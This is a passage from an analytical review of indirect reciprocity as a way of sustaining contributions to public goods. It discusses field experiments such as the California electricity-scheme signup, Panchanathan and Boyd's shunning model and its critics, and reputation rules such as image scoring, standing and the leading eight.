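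### Visible contributions outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, a screen showed donors the relevant record when they had to decide, but neighbours and colleagues have no such screen. Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, tested whether visibility still promotes cooperation among people who live near one another and don't know they are in an experiment.

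Researchers worked with Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian power company that wanted to prevent blackouts. Residents who joined its scheme let the company install a switch that turned down their air conditioning when demand was unusually high. This made the supply more reliable for everyone in the state, but it also made participants' homes warmer on some of the hottest days. The company invited residents of 15 homeowners' associations to join by signing a sheet in a shared area, usually beside the mailboxes. On some sheets they had to write their name and flat number, while on others they wrote only a code, so that neighbours couldn't tell who had signed.

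In the main comparison, 3.0% of residents signed up under codes and 8.8% under names.

| Residents | Number | Signed up under codes | Signed up under names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the main comparison | 1,408 | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| In apartment buildings | 582 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| In row houses or individual homes | 826 | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 1,015 | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 393 | 4.5% | 5.9% |
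| Separate group, invitation without public-good wording | 1,005 | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Visibility nearly tripled participation, although more than nine in ten residents still didn't join when their names would have been visible. The company had previously relied on a $25 payment and expected it to work far better than visibility, but the payment raised participation by only 0.9 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the effect of visibility as over four times that of the payment and its results section as over seven times, while the 2014 reprint has "nearly seven" in both places. The researchers estimate that a payment of $174 would have been needed to match the effect of visibility, but this assumes that each extra dollar works as well as the first 25, which had hardly any effect.

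Residents who used the same sheet were all in the same condition, so the experiment has far fewer than 1,408 independent comparisons. Yoeli and colleagues allowed for this by treating each association as a cluster, but there were only 15.

The researchers used the other comparisons in the table to find out why names worked. If residents were thinking of their reputation, names should matter more where neighbours meet often and expect to remain neighbours. Names did have a larger effect in apartment buildings than in houses, and on owners than on renters, who move more often. This fits indirect reciprocity fairly well, but the sheets in apartment buildings also hung in more conspicuous places, and owners differ from renters in many other ways. The differences persisted when the researchers controlled for factors such as ethnicity, missed payments and past electricity use.

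The test of the wording is less convincing. Another 1,005 residents received an invitation that didn't describe the scheme as a public good. Yoeli and colleagues predicted that names would matter less here, because neighbours have no reason to think badly of someone who declines an ordinary service. The gap between codes and names was smaller, but not significantly so at the 5% level (*P* = 0.098).

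The table shows that the gap is smaller without the public-good wording because sign-up under codes was twice as high, at 6.1% against 3.0% with it. Sign-up under names was almost the same with and without the wording, at 8.8% and 8.6%. If the wording made neighbours' approval more valuable, it should have raised sign-up under names. The appeal to the common good seems to have put people off when sign-up was anonymous, which the theory doesn't predict, though the difference may be due to chance.

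Direct repayment is an unlikely motive here, because the benefit was spread across all of California and a neighbour's share was tiny. It is harder to rule out that people signed because they saw the name of a neighbour they liked or respected, without thinking about their own reputation.

Other field experiments that Yoeli and colleagues review also found that people do more when others can see it. Publishing donors' names increased blood donations in one and gifts to a college charity in another. But revealing who is in a group without revealing what each member gives can have the opposite effect. *Disclosing Group Members’ Identities Reduces Cooperation in an Artefactual Public Goods Field Experiment* (2025) describes a single-round public goods game in Namibian villages, with four players per group and a doubled pool. Some players sat with their group and knew who the other members were,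 while others knew only that their partners were among the eleven other people in their part of the workshop. Each person's contribution stayed secret in both conditions. Players who knew who their partners were contributed less. Knowing who is in the group is therefore no substitute for knowing what each member did, since free riders don't risk their reputation when their contributions stay secret, even among acquaintances.

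None of these studies of visibility followed contributors afterwards to see whether anyone treated them better, and field studies rarely do. In California, nobody recorded whether residents who had signed later got more help from their neighbours than those who hadn't. *Helping in humans and other animals*, a 2017 review, makes this objection to a prominent field study that it doesn't name in the text. The review argues that the study showed that people care about their reputation, but not that others voluntarily reward a good one. People might sign under their own names out of habit or embarrassment even if no neighbour would ever treat them differently for it.

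Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, measured the reward for helping others on a website whose members ask one another for free services. They created new profiles that differed only in their history of serving others and sent requests to members worldwide. Members granted requests more often when the profile showed a history of offering services. This is indirect reciprocity outside the laboratory, since the profiles were invented and no member could have been returning an earlier favour. But the good deeds were of the same kind as the reward, so the experiment covers only the helping game, without a common good to which people might contribute.

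Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, studied 496 people in four rural communities in Colombia and found both direct and indirect reciprocity. Evidence from small communities is closer to everyday life but harder to interpret, because people who know about a good deed have often benefited from it or expect to deal again with the person who did it.

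Two laboratory experiments show why it matters whether people act on what they know about each other's behaviour. When researchers in the United States linked a public goods game to games between pairs of players, so that partners knew each other's contributions, contributions were high. Another team ran the same experiment with students in Romania and found no such effect. According to Yoeli and colleagues, the Romanian students did not penalise those who had behaved badly in the public goods game, so free riders lost nothing even though their contributions were as visible as in the American experiment.

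## When refusing to help free riders is evolutionarily stable

Unlike the Romanian students, someone who penalises free riders helps the whole group, because every contributor gains when free riding is no longer advantageous. It isn't obvious why anyone would do this, or whether people who do could compete with people who leave it to others. Theorists had already encountered this question in models of fines, where the answer is discouraging.

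### The second-order free-rider problem

In the four-player game with a doubled pool, suppose three players pay in €1 each and the fourth free-rides. He is then €1.50 up and each contributor is 50 cents up. If two of the contributors each pay €1 to fine him €3, he ends up €4.50 down, so the fines have made free riding unprofitable. But the two who fined him are 50 cents down, while the third contributor is still 50 cents up. She is a second-order free rider, because she pays into the pool but lets others pay for the enforcement.

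If people copy whoever earns most, or if those who earn most have the most children, contributors who don't punish will gradually replace the punishers. Sigmund describes how cooperation then collapses. When nobody free-rides, there is nobody to fine, so contributors who don't punish earn exactly as much as punishers and can become more common by chance. Whenever a free rider does appear, the non-punishers earn more than the punishers. Eventually there are too few punishers left to deter anyone, and free riders displace both kinds of contributor. Contributors can't protect themselves by withdrawing from the common effort either, because they would then lose the benefits of cooperating, as *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* points out.

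Sigmund argues that fining people who fail to fine free riders merely creates third-order free riders, who fine the free riders but not the people who neglect to fine them, and so on without end. Punishers also have trouble getting established. A few of them among many free riders would have to impose many fines, each at their own expense, while barely reducing the free riders' average income. Some theorists have added a tendency to copy the majority, which protects punishers once they are common but holds them back while they are rare.

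Panchanathan and Boyd proposed that none of this is necessary if people punish free riders by refusing them help in another game.

### How the model works

In the model, a large population forms groups at random, and life in a group has two stages. The first is a collective action, in which each member decides once whether to contribute. A contribution costs the contributor *C* and creates a benefit *B*, which the other members share equally. This is a public goods game in which *C* is the net cost, after subtracting any return the contributor gets from her own contribution.

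The second stage is a mutual aid game, a version of the helping game with many donors and one recipient. In each period one random member becomes needy, and every other member can give up *c* so that she gains *b*. After each period the game continues with probability *w*, so it lasts 1/(1 – *w*) periods on average. People then reproduce according to what they earned in both stages, and their children inherit their strategy.

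| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Members of a group | 100 |
| *C* | Net cost of contributing to the collective action | 5 |
| *B* | Benefit of one contribution, shared by the other members | 10 |
| *c* | Cost of helping a needy member | 1 |
| *b* | Benefit of that help to the needy member | 2 |
| *w* | Probability that mutual aid continues for another period | 0.95 |
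| *e* | Probability that a member who means to help fails to | 0.05 |

There are three strategies to begin with:

- A Defector neither contributes nor helps.
- A Cooperator contributes and tries to help everyone in need.
- A Shunner contributes and tries to help needy people in good standing, but never those in bad standing.

Illness or an accident sometimes stops Cooperators and Shunners from doing what they try to do. Everyone starts life in good standing. A person who doesn't contribute to the collective action falls into bad standing permanently. A contributor who fails to help someone in good standing, deliberately or by accident, loses her own good standing until she next helps a needy person. Refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't harm a person's own standing, so a Shunner can refuse to help a Defector and still expect help herself.

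This stability depends heavily on the assumptions that every member knows every other member's full record and that free riding in the collective action damages a reputation more than failing to help does. Panchanathan and Boyd chose a lifelong penalty for free riding for simplicity, but the penalty does have to be harsher than the one for failing to help. If a free rider could restore her reputation by helping once, she would skip the contribution, help the next needy person and return to good standing, having saved *C*. The model leaves open the empirical question of whether real people excuse justified refusals in this way.

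### Why Defectors cannot invade

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone follows it, the rare person who follows a different one does worse. A lone Defector among Shunners receives the benefit of everybody else's contributions, just as they do, and saves *C*. But nobody ever helps her. Shunners therefore keep her out when mutual aid is worth more to a member than the contribution costs:

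((*n* – 1)/*n*) × ((1 – *e*)/(1 – *w*)) × (*b* – *c*) × (1 – *we*) > *C*.

The first factor comes from how often a member is needy and how often she helps. In any period she has a 1/*n* chance of being the needy one, and then the *n* – 1 others can each give her *b*. Otherwise someone else is needy, and helping costs her *c*. Her average gain per period is therefore (*n* – 1)/*n* × (*b* – *c*), which is close to *b* – *c* in a large group.

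Dividing by 1 – *w* multiplies this by the expected number of periods, and 1 – *e* is the share of intended help that arrives. The last factor, 1 – *we*, allows for needy people who get no help because of their own earlier mistake. Nobody can have made a mistake before the first period, but a share *w* of all periods come later, and in those the probability that the needy person failed to help in the period before is about *e*.

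With the values in the table, the left side is

0.99 × 19 × 1 × 0.9525 = 17.9,

more than three times the contribution of 5. A Shunner among Shunners earns 10 from the others' contributions, pays 5 for her own and gains 17.9 from mutual aid, 22.9 in all. The lone Defector gets only the 10.

The length of the relationship matters most. At *w* = 0.95, mutual aid lasts 20 periods on average. With everything else unchanged, the condition fails once *w* drops below about 0.82, or 5.5 expected periods. People who will soon move away have too little future help to lose. This is consistent with the Californian electricity scheme, where visible names had a larger effect on owners than on renters.

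A population of Defectors is also stable. A lone Shunner among them loses 5 and gets nothing back. A lone Cooperator would lose nearly 24 because, unlike the Shunner, she would keep helping Defectors who never help her. If a share *p* of the population are Shunners, mutual aid is worth roughly 17.9*p* to each of them. They therefore spread at the expense of Defectors if *p* exceeds 5/17.9, or about 28%, and die out below that tipping point.

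### Why mistakes protect Shunners but undermine punishers

Cooperators are the second-order free riders of this model, since they contribute but never enforce anything. The condition for Shunners to keep them out is simply

*wec* > 0.

It holds whenever mutual aid can last more than one period, people sometimes fail to help by accident, and helping costs something. The two strategies differ only in how they treat a contributor who has just failed to help. A Cooperator pays *c* to help her, while a Shunner keeps the money. In the paper's example, this costs a Cooperator around 0.9 units over the life of a group. That is small compared with a total of 22.9, but natural selection can act on small differences if they consistently favour the same strategy.

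With fines, mistakes have the opposite effect. If nobody makes mistakes, punishers earn the same as contributors who don't punish. When people occasionally slip, punishers bear the cost of fining them and earn less than the other contributors. A Shunner who meets someone who has slipped saves the cost of a gift by refusing to help. Shunning therefore doesn't need an endless series of higher-order punishers to enforce it, because it already benefits the Shunner.

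But shunning is stable only if people sometimes make mistakes. If *e* were zero, Shunners and Cooperators would earn the same, and Cooperators could become common enough by chance for Defectors to exploit them. Panchanathan and Boyd considered only mistakes in helping. They left out mistakes in contributing because these "complicate the model without qualitatively altering the results", and disagreements about what someone did because the mathematics became intractable. Later work showed that both omissions matter.

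### The same pressure can enforce harmful norms

The condition for Shunners to be stable against Defectors doesn't depend on the benefit *B*. Both types benefit from other members' contributions, so *B* cancels out, leaving only the cost of contributing and the value of mutual aid. Shunners, who refuse to help anyone who doesn't contribute, can therefore enforce any practice that costs less than the help at stake is worth, whether or not it benefits the group.

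Suppose that the collective action is a ceremony that takes 12 units of payoff from each member and benefits nobody. Mutual aid is still worth 17.9, so people who take part end up with 5.9, and someone who refuses ends up with nothing. Everyone would be 12 units better off if the group dropped the ceremony and kept the mutual aid, but no member gains by stopping alone. The model therefore explains how a group can hold its members to whatever it already expects of them, but not why those expectations would serve the common good.

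### Why Shunners cannot get started

Panchanathan and Boyd think it unlikely that contributing and mutual aid evolved together. They think it more likely that people first helped one another in need and only later began to refuse help to those who didn't contribute. To examine the later step, they added a fourth strategy, the Reciprocator. Reciprocators don't contribute, and they help people in good standing, which they judge only by behaviour in the mutual aid game.

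A lone Shunner who joins a group of Reciprocators contributes and then regards all her neighbours as free riders. When one of them needs help, she refuses. The Reciprocators consider that neighbour blameless, so they judge her refusal to be bad behaviour and refuse to help her in turn. Because the Reciprocators are in the majority, she loses nearly all the help she could have had. With the values in the table, she ends up with a net loss of about 3 units, while each Reciprocator earns about 17.9.

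She might do better if Shunners tended to end up in the same groups, as they would if group members were relatives. Panchanathan and Boyd measure this tendency with a number *r*, which works much like the biologists' coefficient of relatedness, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If groups are large, *r* is small and nobody makes mistakes, rare Shunners spread among Reciprocators when

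*r* × [*B* + (2*bw* – *c*)/(1 – *w*)] > *C* + (*wb* – *c*)/(1 – *w*).

The right side is what a Shunner loses, which is *C* plus part of the mutual aid that a Reciprocator gets. That aid is worth (*b* – *c*)/(1 – *w*), but the Reciprocators still think well of the Shunner in the first period and would give her *b* if she were needy then. Subtracting this *b* leaves a loss of mutual aid worth (*wb* – *c*)/(1 – *w*).

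The left side is what a Shunner gains from being with other Shunners. They contribute, which is worth *B*, and they help her. The benefit *b* counts twice because Shunners who help a needy Shunner also recover their good standing with the Reciprocators. If the next needy person is a Shunner, Shunners and Reciprocators help her.

For this comparison the paper has contributors give up much less, with *C* = 1 and *B* = 10. If mutual aid lasts 20 periods on average, the condition becomes 66*r* > 19, so *r* must exceed 0.29. The condition assumes that *r* is small, which 0.29 is not. A fuller calculation without that assumption gives a threshold of about 0.36, between the relatedness of half-siblings and full siblings. Against Defectors, the same reasoning gives a threshold of only 1/30, because Defectors don't help anyone and a Shunner therefore has no mutual aid to lose.

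Longer relationships make it easier for Shunners to spread among Defectors, because the few Shunners who find one another benefit for longer, but harder for them to spread among Reciprocators, because a Shunner's conflict with her neighbours lasts longer and harms her more. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton had argued that a little clustering lets reciprocators invade a population of defectors but never the reverse, so that social evolution has a ratchet. Panchanathan and Boyd found no such ratchet between mutual aid and contributing, so biologists' usual account of how reciprocity began doesn't carry over.

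Shunners can displace Reciprocators when clustering is strong and mutual aid is brief, for instance with *r* = 0.25 and *w* below 0.9. Panchanathan and Boyd add that Shunners would then be vulnerable to Defectors, but this seems too pessimistic. With the small contribution they assume here, their own condition for Shunners to resist Defectors holds once mutual aid lasts slightly more than one period on average. Shunners could therefore both get started and survive when mutual aid lasts on average from about one period to nearly ten. However, this requires groups of close relatives, and the puzzle was how large groups of unrelated people cooperate.

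If groups form at random, Shunners and Reciprocators are both stable, and which one wins depends on the starting point. A strategy's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population moves towards that strategy. Longer mutual aid shrinks the Shunners' basin. But whenever Shunners can resist Defectors and *B* is larger than *C*, they have the larger basin, because they need less than half the population to take over from Reciprocators. Random fluctuations tend to carry a population into the larger basin in the long run. Competition between groups, or imitation of successful groups, should also favour Shunners, because their groups are richer by *B* – *C* per member.

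Panchanathan and Boyd suggest these processes as possible explanations and don't build them into the model. If these explanations are right, useful norms should arise more readily than harmful ones, since a harmful norm leaves the group poorer than neighbouring groups. But a harmful norm that already exists can still be hard to replace. Panchanathan and Boyd also considered a population of Shunners in which a few people want to switch from one collective action to another, such as from clearing the forest to preserving it. The reformers fare about as badly as Shunners among Reciprocators because, like those Shunners, they don't do what their neighbours expect and they think badly of neighbours who do.

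### Fowler's objection

Panchanathan and Boyd showed that Shunners beat players who help too freely. Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that they had left out the players most likely to cause trouble, the "second-round defectors" who contribute to the collective action and then receive aid without ever giving it. In his simplified version of the model, cooperation breaks down once these defectors enter the population, and he concluded that the free-rider problem remained unsolved. Panchanathan and Boyd published a reply alongside his objection in *Nature*.

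Fowler is right that none of the original strategies behaves like this, but the rules of the original model already determine how such a player would fare. She contributes, so she starts the mutual aid game in good standing. In the first period someone else is almost certainly needy and, like everybody, in good standing. The second-round defector loses her standing by not helping, and she never recovers it because she would have to help somebody to do so. She can therefore receive help only if she is needy at the very start. That chance is worth 1.9 units on average, compared with the 17.9 that a Shunner gains.

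| Lone player among Shunners | Net gain from the collective action | Net gain from mutual aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Shunner | 5 | 17.9 | 22.9 |
| Cooperator | 5 | 17.0 | 22.0 |
| Defector | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Contributes, never helps | 5 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Reciprocator, who helps but doesn't contribute | 10 | about –18 | about –8 |
| Contributes, judges others only by their helping | 5 | 17.9 | 22.9 |

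Under the standing rule, Fowler's player does worse than even the ordinary Defector, because she gives something up to earn a good reputation and then forfeits it. She would do better than a Shunner only if mutual aid lasted no more than about two periods, but with these values it must last at least 5.5 periods for Shunners to resist Defectors.

The objection succeeds against a looser version of the mechanism, in which people reward contributors without asking whether those contributors help others. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, tested this in a larger model with 15 strategies, including Fowler's. A population that helped all contributors could keep out players who free-rode from the start. But players who contributed and didn't help could invade, and once they had spread, full defectors could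 invade too. Only rules that considered conduct in both games resisted every kind of defector.

In the experiments, donors in Hamburg saw both records and refused free riders more often. For this behaviour to be stable, they would also have to refuse contributors who didn't help, and excuse players who had refused only free riders.

### Players who contribute but ignore the link

The player in the last row of the table is more troublesome than Fowler's. She is a Reciprocator who contributes and helps like everyone else, but ignores who contributed when deciding whom to help. *Linkage Based on the Kandori Norm Successfully Sustains Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Inaba and Takahashi, 2019) describes how such players can undermine contributions. As long as everyone contributes, they make the same decisions and earn the same as the Shunners, so they can become more common by chance. When enough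 people ignore who contributed, Reciprocators who don't contribute can spread, and contributions collapse although people go on helping one another.

A rule that nobody has occasion to apply can disappear without anyone noticing. On a road where every household has shovelled for twenty years, many people may be willing to give a non-shoveller a lift, but nobody can tell until somebody stops shovelling. This isn't strictly the second-order free-rider problem, because someone who overlooks free riding saves nothing by doing so.

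Mistakes in contributing would reveal the difference, but Panchanathan and Boyd thought they could leave these mistakes out. Inaba and Takahashi studied their effect in computer simulations of 100 players. The players faced the same costs and benefits as in the original example, then played 20 periods of a helping game with one recipient per donor. Each population began with only Shunners and evolved for 10,000 generations, with occasional mutants. In simulations with errors, the probability of an error was 5%.

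Shunners who used the standing rule resisted invasion by Defectors, Cooperators and ordinary Reciprocators, regardless of the kinds of errors players made. They resisted contributing Reciprocators only if players sometimes failed to contribute by mistake and everyone perceived one another's actions correctly. If players sometimes misperceived these actions, contributing Reciprocators invaded. This is a serious weakness because people outside the laboratory often misjudge one another.

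The most effective remedy was a stricter rule called kandori, under which helping someone in bad standing is itself an offence. Under the standing rule, a Reciprocator who contributes loses her standing with Shunners only indirectly. A Shunner refuses to help someone who failed to contribute, the Reciprocator considers this refusal unjustified and denies the Shunner help, and other Shunners then hold that denial against her. Under kandori, she loses her standing as soon as she helps a free rider. This considerably increased the Shunners' lead over Reciprocators, and Shunners kept them out even when players misperceived one another.

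Severity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because an even harsher rule did worst of all. Under that rule, only people who help others in good standing gain good standing themselves. Refusing to help a free rider therefore earns a person bad standing, so Shunners who use the rule soon start condemning one another.

Even kandori works only if players occasionally fail to contribute. In the simulations without such failures, Shunners and contributing Reciprocators remained tied under every rule. Inaba and Takahashi also only had players compete with others who used the same rule of judgement, so their results don't show that kandori would prevail in a society where people judge by different rules. They acknowledge that Ohtsuki and Iwasa had found kandori unstable when people misread a person's reputation rather than a particular action. Inaba and Takahashi found a rule that makes the link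 between the games robust against one plausible kind of error, but that is too little to support their conclusion that linking the games is one of the most effective solutions to the dilemma.

### Who pays for the information

In all these models, people know one another's records without effort. In practice, someone has to watch, remember and pass the word on, and people can leave that work to others. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, therefore treat the assessment system as a common good. Players who don't contribute to it can make the whole arrangement collapse. Their solution is to give anyone who fails to contribute a bad image before the helping begins, so that discriminating donors refuse to help them. This is the carrot mechanism with the reputation system as the public good. It shifts the problem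 more than it removes it, because someone still has to find out who contributed.

*Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) models a simpler sanction that needs no second game. Players avoid free riders and so keep them out of later rounds of the public goods game. Avoiding a free rider doesn't lower a player's payoff, whereas expelling one does, and cooperation evolved more readily with this option even though players sometimes made the wrong decision. But the method works only for goods from which a group can exclude people, such as a shared harvest. A group can't exclude a neighbour from a stable climate, or from a cleared road that has no gate. For goods like these, help in a separate game may be the only thing contributors can withhold.

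### Which public good the reward supports

People also belong to several groups at once, and contributing to one may mean not contributing to another. In Schnell and Muthukrishna's model, players can contribute to their own group's pool or to a global one. Local contributors displaced global ones unless the global pool was enormously more productive.

One of their examples, with five local groups, shows why. A contribution that costs 1 becomes 3 in the global pool or 2 in the local one, so everyone would be better off if all contributed globally. But suppose the members of one group switch to their local pool together. Each gives up her group's fifth of the global return, which is 0.6, and gains 2, while still benefiting from the other four groups' global contributions. Switching stops benefiting the group only if the global pool returns more than five times as much as the local one, and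 the required ratio rises with the number of groups. Reputation doesn't prevent the switch, because the people who might refuse to help the switchers have switched too.

Gross and colleagues objected that these players meet only their own group in the mutual aid game. They also reported an experiment in which players often met partners from other groups. Participants helped outsiders about as readily as insiders, and outsiders rewarded global contributors more than those who had contributed only to their own group. That makes sense, since a local contribution is worth nothing to an outsider.

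Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Reply to Gross et al*, accepted that frequent contact across groups would make global cooperation more stable. But they answered that people meet members of their own community more often, almost by definition, and that in their model local contributors can take over once roughly a quarter of a player's encounters are with like-minded people. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how often people deal with outsiders, which a model can't settle and which surely differs between a mountain village and a large city.

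### Where the link could come from

None of this explains how people came to connect the two games. Inaba and Takahashi confirm that a population which ignores contributions keeps Shunners out, and in 2019 they still left the transition to shunning for future research. Like Panchanathan and Boyd, they think helping probably came first, because contributions to a common good need support to last, and mutual aid could provide it. Their possible explanations for the transition include small populations and high mutation rates, either of which could take a group past the tipping point by chance, as well as learning, migration towards more successful groups and competition between groups.

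People can also change a norm by discussing it, which the models don't allow. A mutant Shunner starts refusing to help her neighbours without announcing her rule, so they can't know that she expects them to shovel. Neighbours who agree at a meeting that everyone must shovel change their rule together, and in the model a group that switches together avoids the mutual disapproval that ruins a lone Shunner. The agreement would then hold for the reason given by the condition against Defectors, as long as mutual aid on the road was worth more than an hour of shovelling.

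*How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation* argues that most theories of the origin of cooperation assume communities that are already harmonious enough for mutual aid. It starts earlier, with negative indirect reciprocity, in which people exploit someone who has a bad reputation and bystanders let it happen. This requires less goodwill than mutual aid, because a thief needs no extra incentive to steal from an outcast and bystanders only have to stay out of it. If a good reputation first mattered as protection against being robbed, failing to contribute to a common good could have become another way to lose that reputation before anyone had much help to withhold.

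## Which refusals count against the person who refuses

A donor who refuses to help a free rider loses little only if onlookers don't hold the refusal against them. At the stakes of the Hamburg experiment, the donor gains by refusing only if this lowers their chance of later getting a gift by less than 2.50/4, or 62.5 percentage points. Panchanathan and Boyd's model avoids the problem by assuming that refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't harm the refuser. Experiments have given mixed results on whether people judge one another this way.

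### Image scoring and standing

Suppose Anna refuses Ben a lift because he never shovels. A week later, Anna needs help, and Clara, who knows about the refusal, has to decide whether to help her.

Under image scoring, Clara considers only what Anna did. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave every player a score that starts at zero, rises by one when she helps and falls by one when she refuses. Donors help anyone whose score reaches some threshold. Anna loses a point for refusing Ben, even though he is a free rider. Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge that a donor who refuses low scorers lowers her own score.

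Under the standing rule, Clara also considers whom Anna refused. The economist Robert Sugden proposed this rule in 1986, and the biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein applied it to indirect reciprocity in 2001. As in Panchanathan and Boyd's model, a refusal counts against someone only if the person they refused was in good standing. Ben wasn't, so Clara doesn't hold the refusal against Anna. Researchers call Ben's reputation second-order information because Clara uses it to judge Anna rather than Ben.

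Theorists have proposed several other rules, which differ only in how people should be judged when they help or refuse someone with a bad reputation.

| Rule | Helped someone good | Refused someone good | Helped someone bad | Refused someone bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Standing, simplest version | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
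| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Staying | Good | Bad | No change | No change |

The first four rows follow a comparison by Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that stern judging emerged in an evolutionary model. Inaba and Takahashi call this rule kandori. Shunning is the harsh rule that did worst in their simulations. Panchanathan and Boyd's Shunners don't use it, despite their name. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, proposed staying, under which onlookers don't judge how anyone treats a person with a bad name.

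### Why mistakes undermine image scoring

Image scoring did well in Nowak and Sigmund's first simulation, which had 100 players who each took part in 2.5 encounters on average. A helper gave up a tenth of what the recipient gained. After 166 generations, every player followed the same strategy of helping anyone whose score was zero or higher. When the simulation also allowed occasional mutations, however, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Discriminating players displaced defectors, players who helped everybody became common by chance, and defectors then returned to exploit them.

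The underlying flaw in scoring is that it gives nobody a selfish reason to help some people and refuse others. Anna earns the same point for driving Ben as for driving the keenest shoveller on the road, so she should drive both if a point is worth the trip to her, and neither if it isn't. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, calls this a dilemma, since refusing low scorers harms a donor's reputation and helping them erodes cooperation.

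The flaw doesn't show while everyone has a good reputation, but it does once people make mistakes. In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Panchanathan and Boyd concluded that indirect reciprocity can't then be based on image scoring, but is evolutionarily stable when based on standing.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose everybody judges others by their last decision alone, and that a share *e* of intended gifts fails by accident. Let *g* be the share of people with a good name. Under scoring, a donor finishes the round with a good name only if her recipient had one and her gift arrives, so

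next *g* = (1 – *e*) × *g*.

If 5% of gifts fail, only 36% of people still have a good name after 20 rounds, and in the end nobody does. One accident makes the next donor refuse on purpose, her refusal gives another donor a reason to refuse her, and so on. Under the simplest version of standing, a donor also finishes with a good name if her recipient had a bad one, so

next *g* = (1 – *e*) × *g* + (1 – *g*).

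This settles at 1/(1 + *e*), or about 95%. Accidents still happen, but they don't set off further refusals.

In Panchanathan and Boyd's model of linked games, scoring people by their last decision would do even more damage. The first time a free rider fell ill, the other 99 members of his group would refuse to help him and so lose their good reputations. Nobody would then help the next member who fell ill, and mutual aid would end.

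Roberts proposes a solution that keeps image scores. In his model, donors choose a recipient from their group or choose nobody, so they can pass over a free rider by helping someone else, without refusing anyone. Cooperation was almost complete when donors could choose, whereas random pairing produced cycles like those that Nowak and Sigmund had found. But people can't always choose who asks them for help. If only Ben asks Anna, she has to either help him or refuse him.

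### What the leading eight rules have in common

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable despite errors. Each rule in their model has two parts. The first specifies whether a donor should help in each of four situations, which depend on whether she and the recipient have good or bad reputations. The second specifies how onlookers should judge her in each of eight situations, which depend on the two reputations and whether she helped. Each of these 12 instructions has two possible settings, which makes 2¹² = 4,096 rules. They found eight that could maintain cooperation, now known as the "leading eight", which do not include image scoring.

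Under all of the leading eight norms, helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad. A good person can also refuse a bad one without losing her good reputation. The norms differ on some other cases, such as whether helping a bad person is bad. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the eight whose judgments don't depend on the donor's own earlier reputation.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that the whole population shares one opinion of each person, and tested each rule only against people who judged others the same way. In *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013) let each player form their own opinions and added invaders who judged differently. The leading eight were again stable and earned the highest payoffs among the stable rules. In every stable rule they list, refusing to help a good person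 counts as bad, and good people never help bad ones.

### The experiment with a player who always refused

In an early Swiss experiment, donors favoured people with a generous record (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000, *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*). This result fits standing as well as the image scoring named in the title, because people who usually help usually have good standing too.

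Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, designed an experiment to tell the two rules apart. They formed 23 groups of seven and secretly instructed one member of each group to refuse every request for help. Scorers and people who judge by standing should both refuse to help such a player. But when someone else has refused him, a scorer should count that refusal against her, whereas a person who judges by standing should excuse it.

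Over 16 rounds, donors turned down people who had refused the planted player almost as often as image scoring predicted, and much more often than standing predicted. The people who had refused the planted player also refused others less often, as if to make up for it. Under standing they would have had nothing to make up for, so Milinski infers that they expected others to count the refusal against them. Nowak and Sigmund had simulated a similar strategy, in which players with a low score help anyone, whatever the recipient's record, to raise their own score.

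The experimenters displayed second-order information in 12 of the groups and not in 11, and this made no obvious difference. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, take this to imply that people don't use second-order information. Milinski's explanation is that all the players had watched every decision anyway. They probably learned little from the display, so the comparison between the groups is weak evidence. The penalties for refusing the planted player are much better evidence of whether people use second-order information.

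This result fits poorly with the carrot mechanism. Panchanathan and Boyd's arrangement is stable because people excuse justified refusals, but people in this experiment mostly did not excuse them.

### Why people might keep score

Milinski's explanation is that standing requires too much information. To find out whether Anna's refusal was justified, Clara needs to know Ben's standing. If Ben's last decision was also a refusal, she needs to know whether that one was justified, which depends on whom he refused, and so on. If she missed one of these decisions, she may be unable to judge Anna. Missing a few decisions matters much less with a score, because someone with a score of +15 would still have a positive one. Milinski suspects that standing failed too often in the past, so people came to prefer a less precise rule that they could apply. The 2001 paper suggests more specifically that standing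 may demand too much working memory.

The players in that experiment had seen everything, so missing information can't explain the results. Standing also doesn't always require people to go back through history. If Clara updates her opinion of each neighbour each time she sees them act, she only has to remember who is currently in good standing. That is still a lot to track in a fast game with seven players under pseudonyms, so limited memory remains a plausible explanation.

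The difficulty is also smaller when the person refused is a free rider in a separate game. Ben has a bad reputation because he didn't shovel, which everyone on the road could see, so Clara doesn't need to ask whom he refused or why. The experiment with the planted player had no public pool, so every bad reputation came from a refusal.

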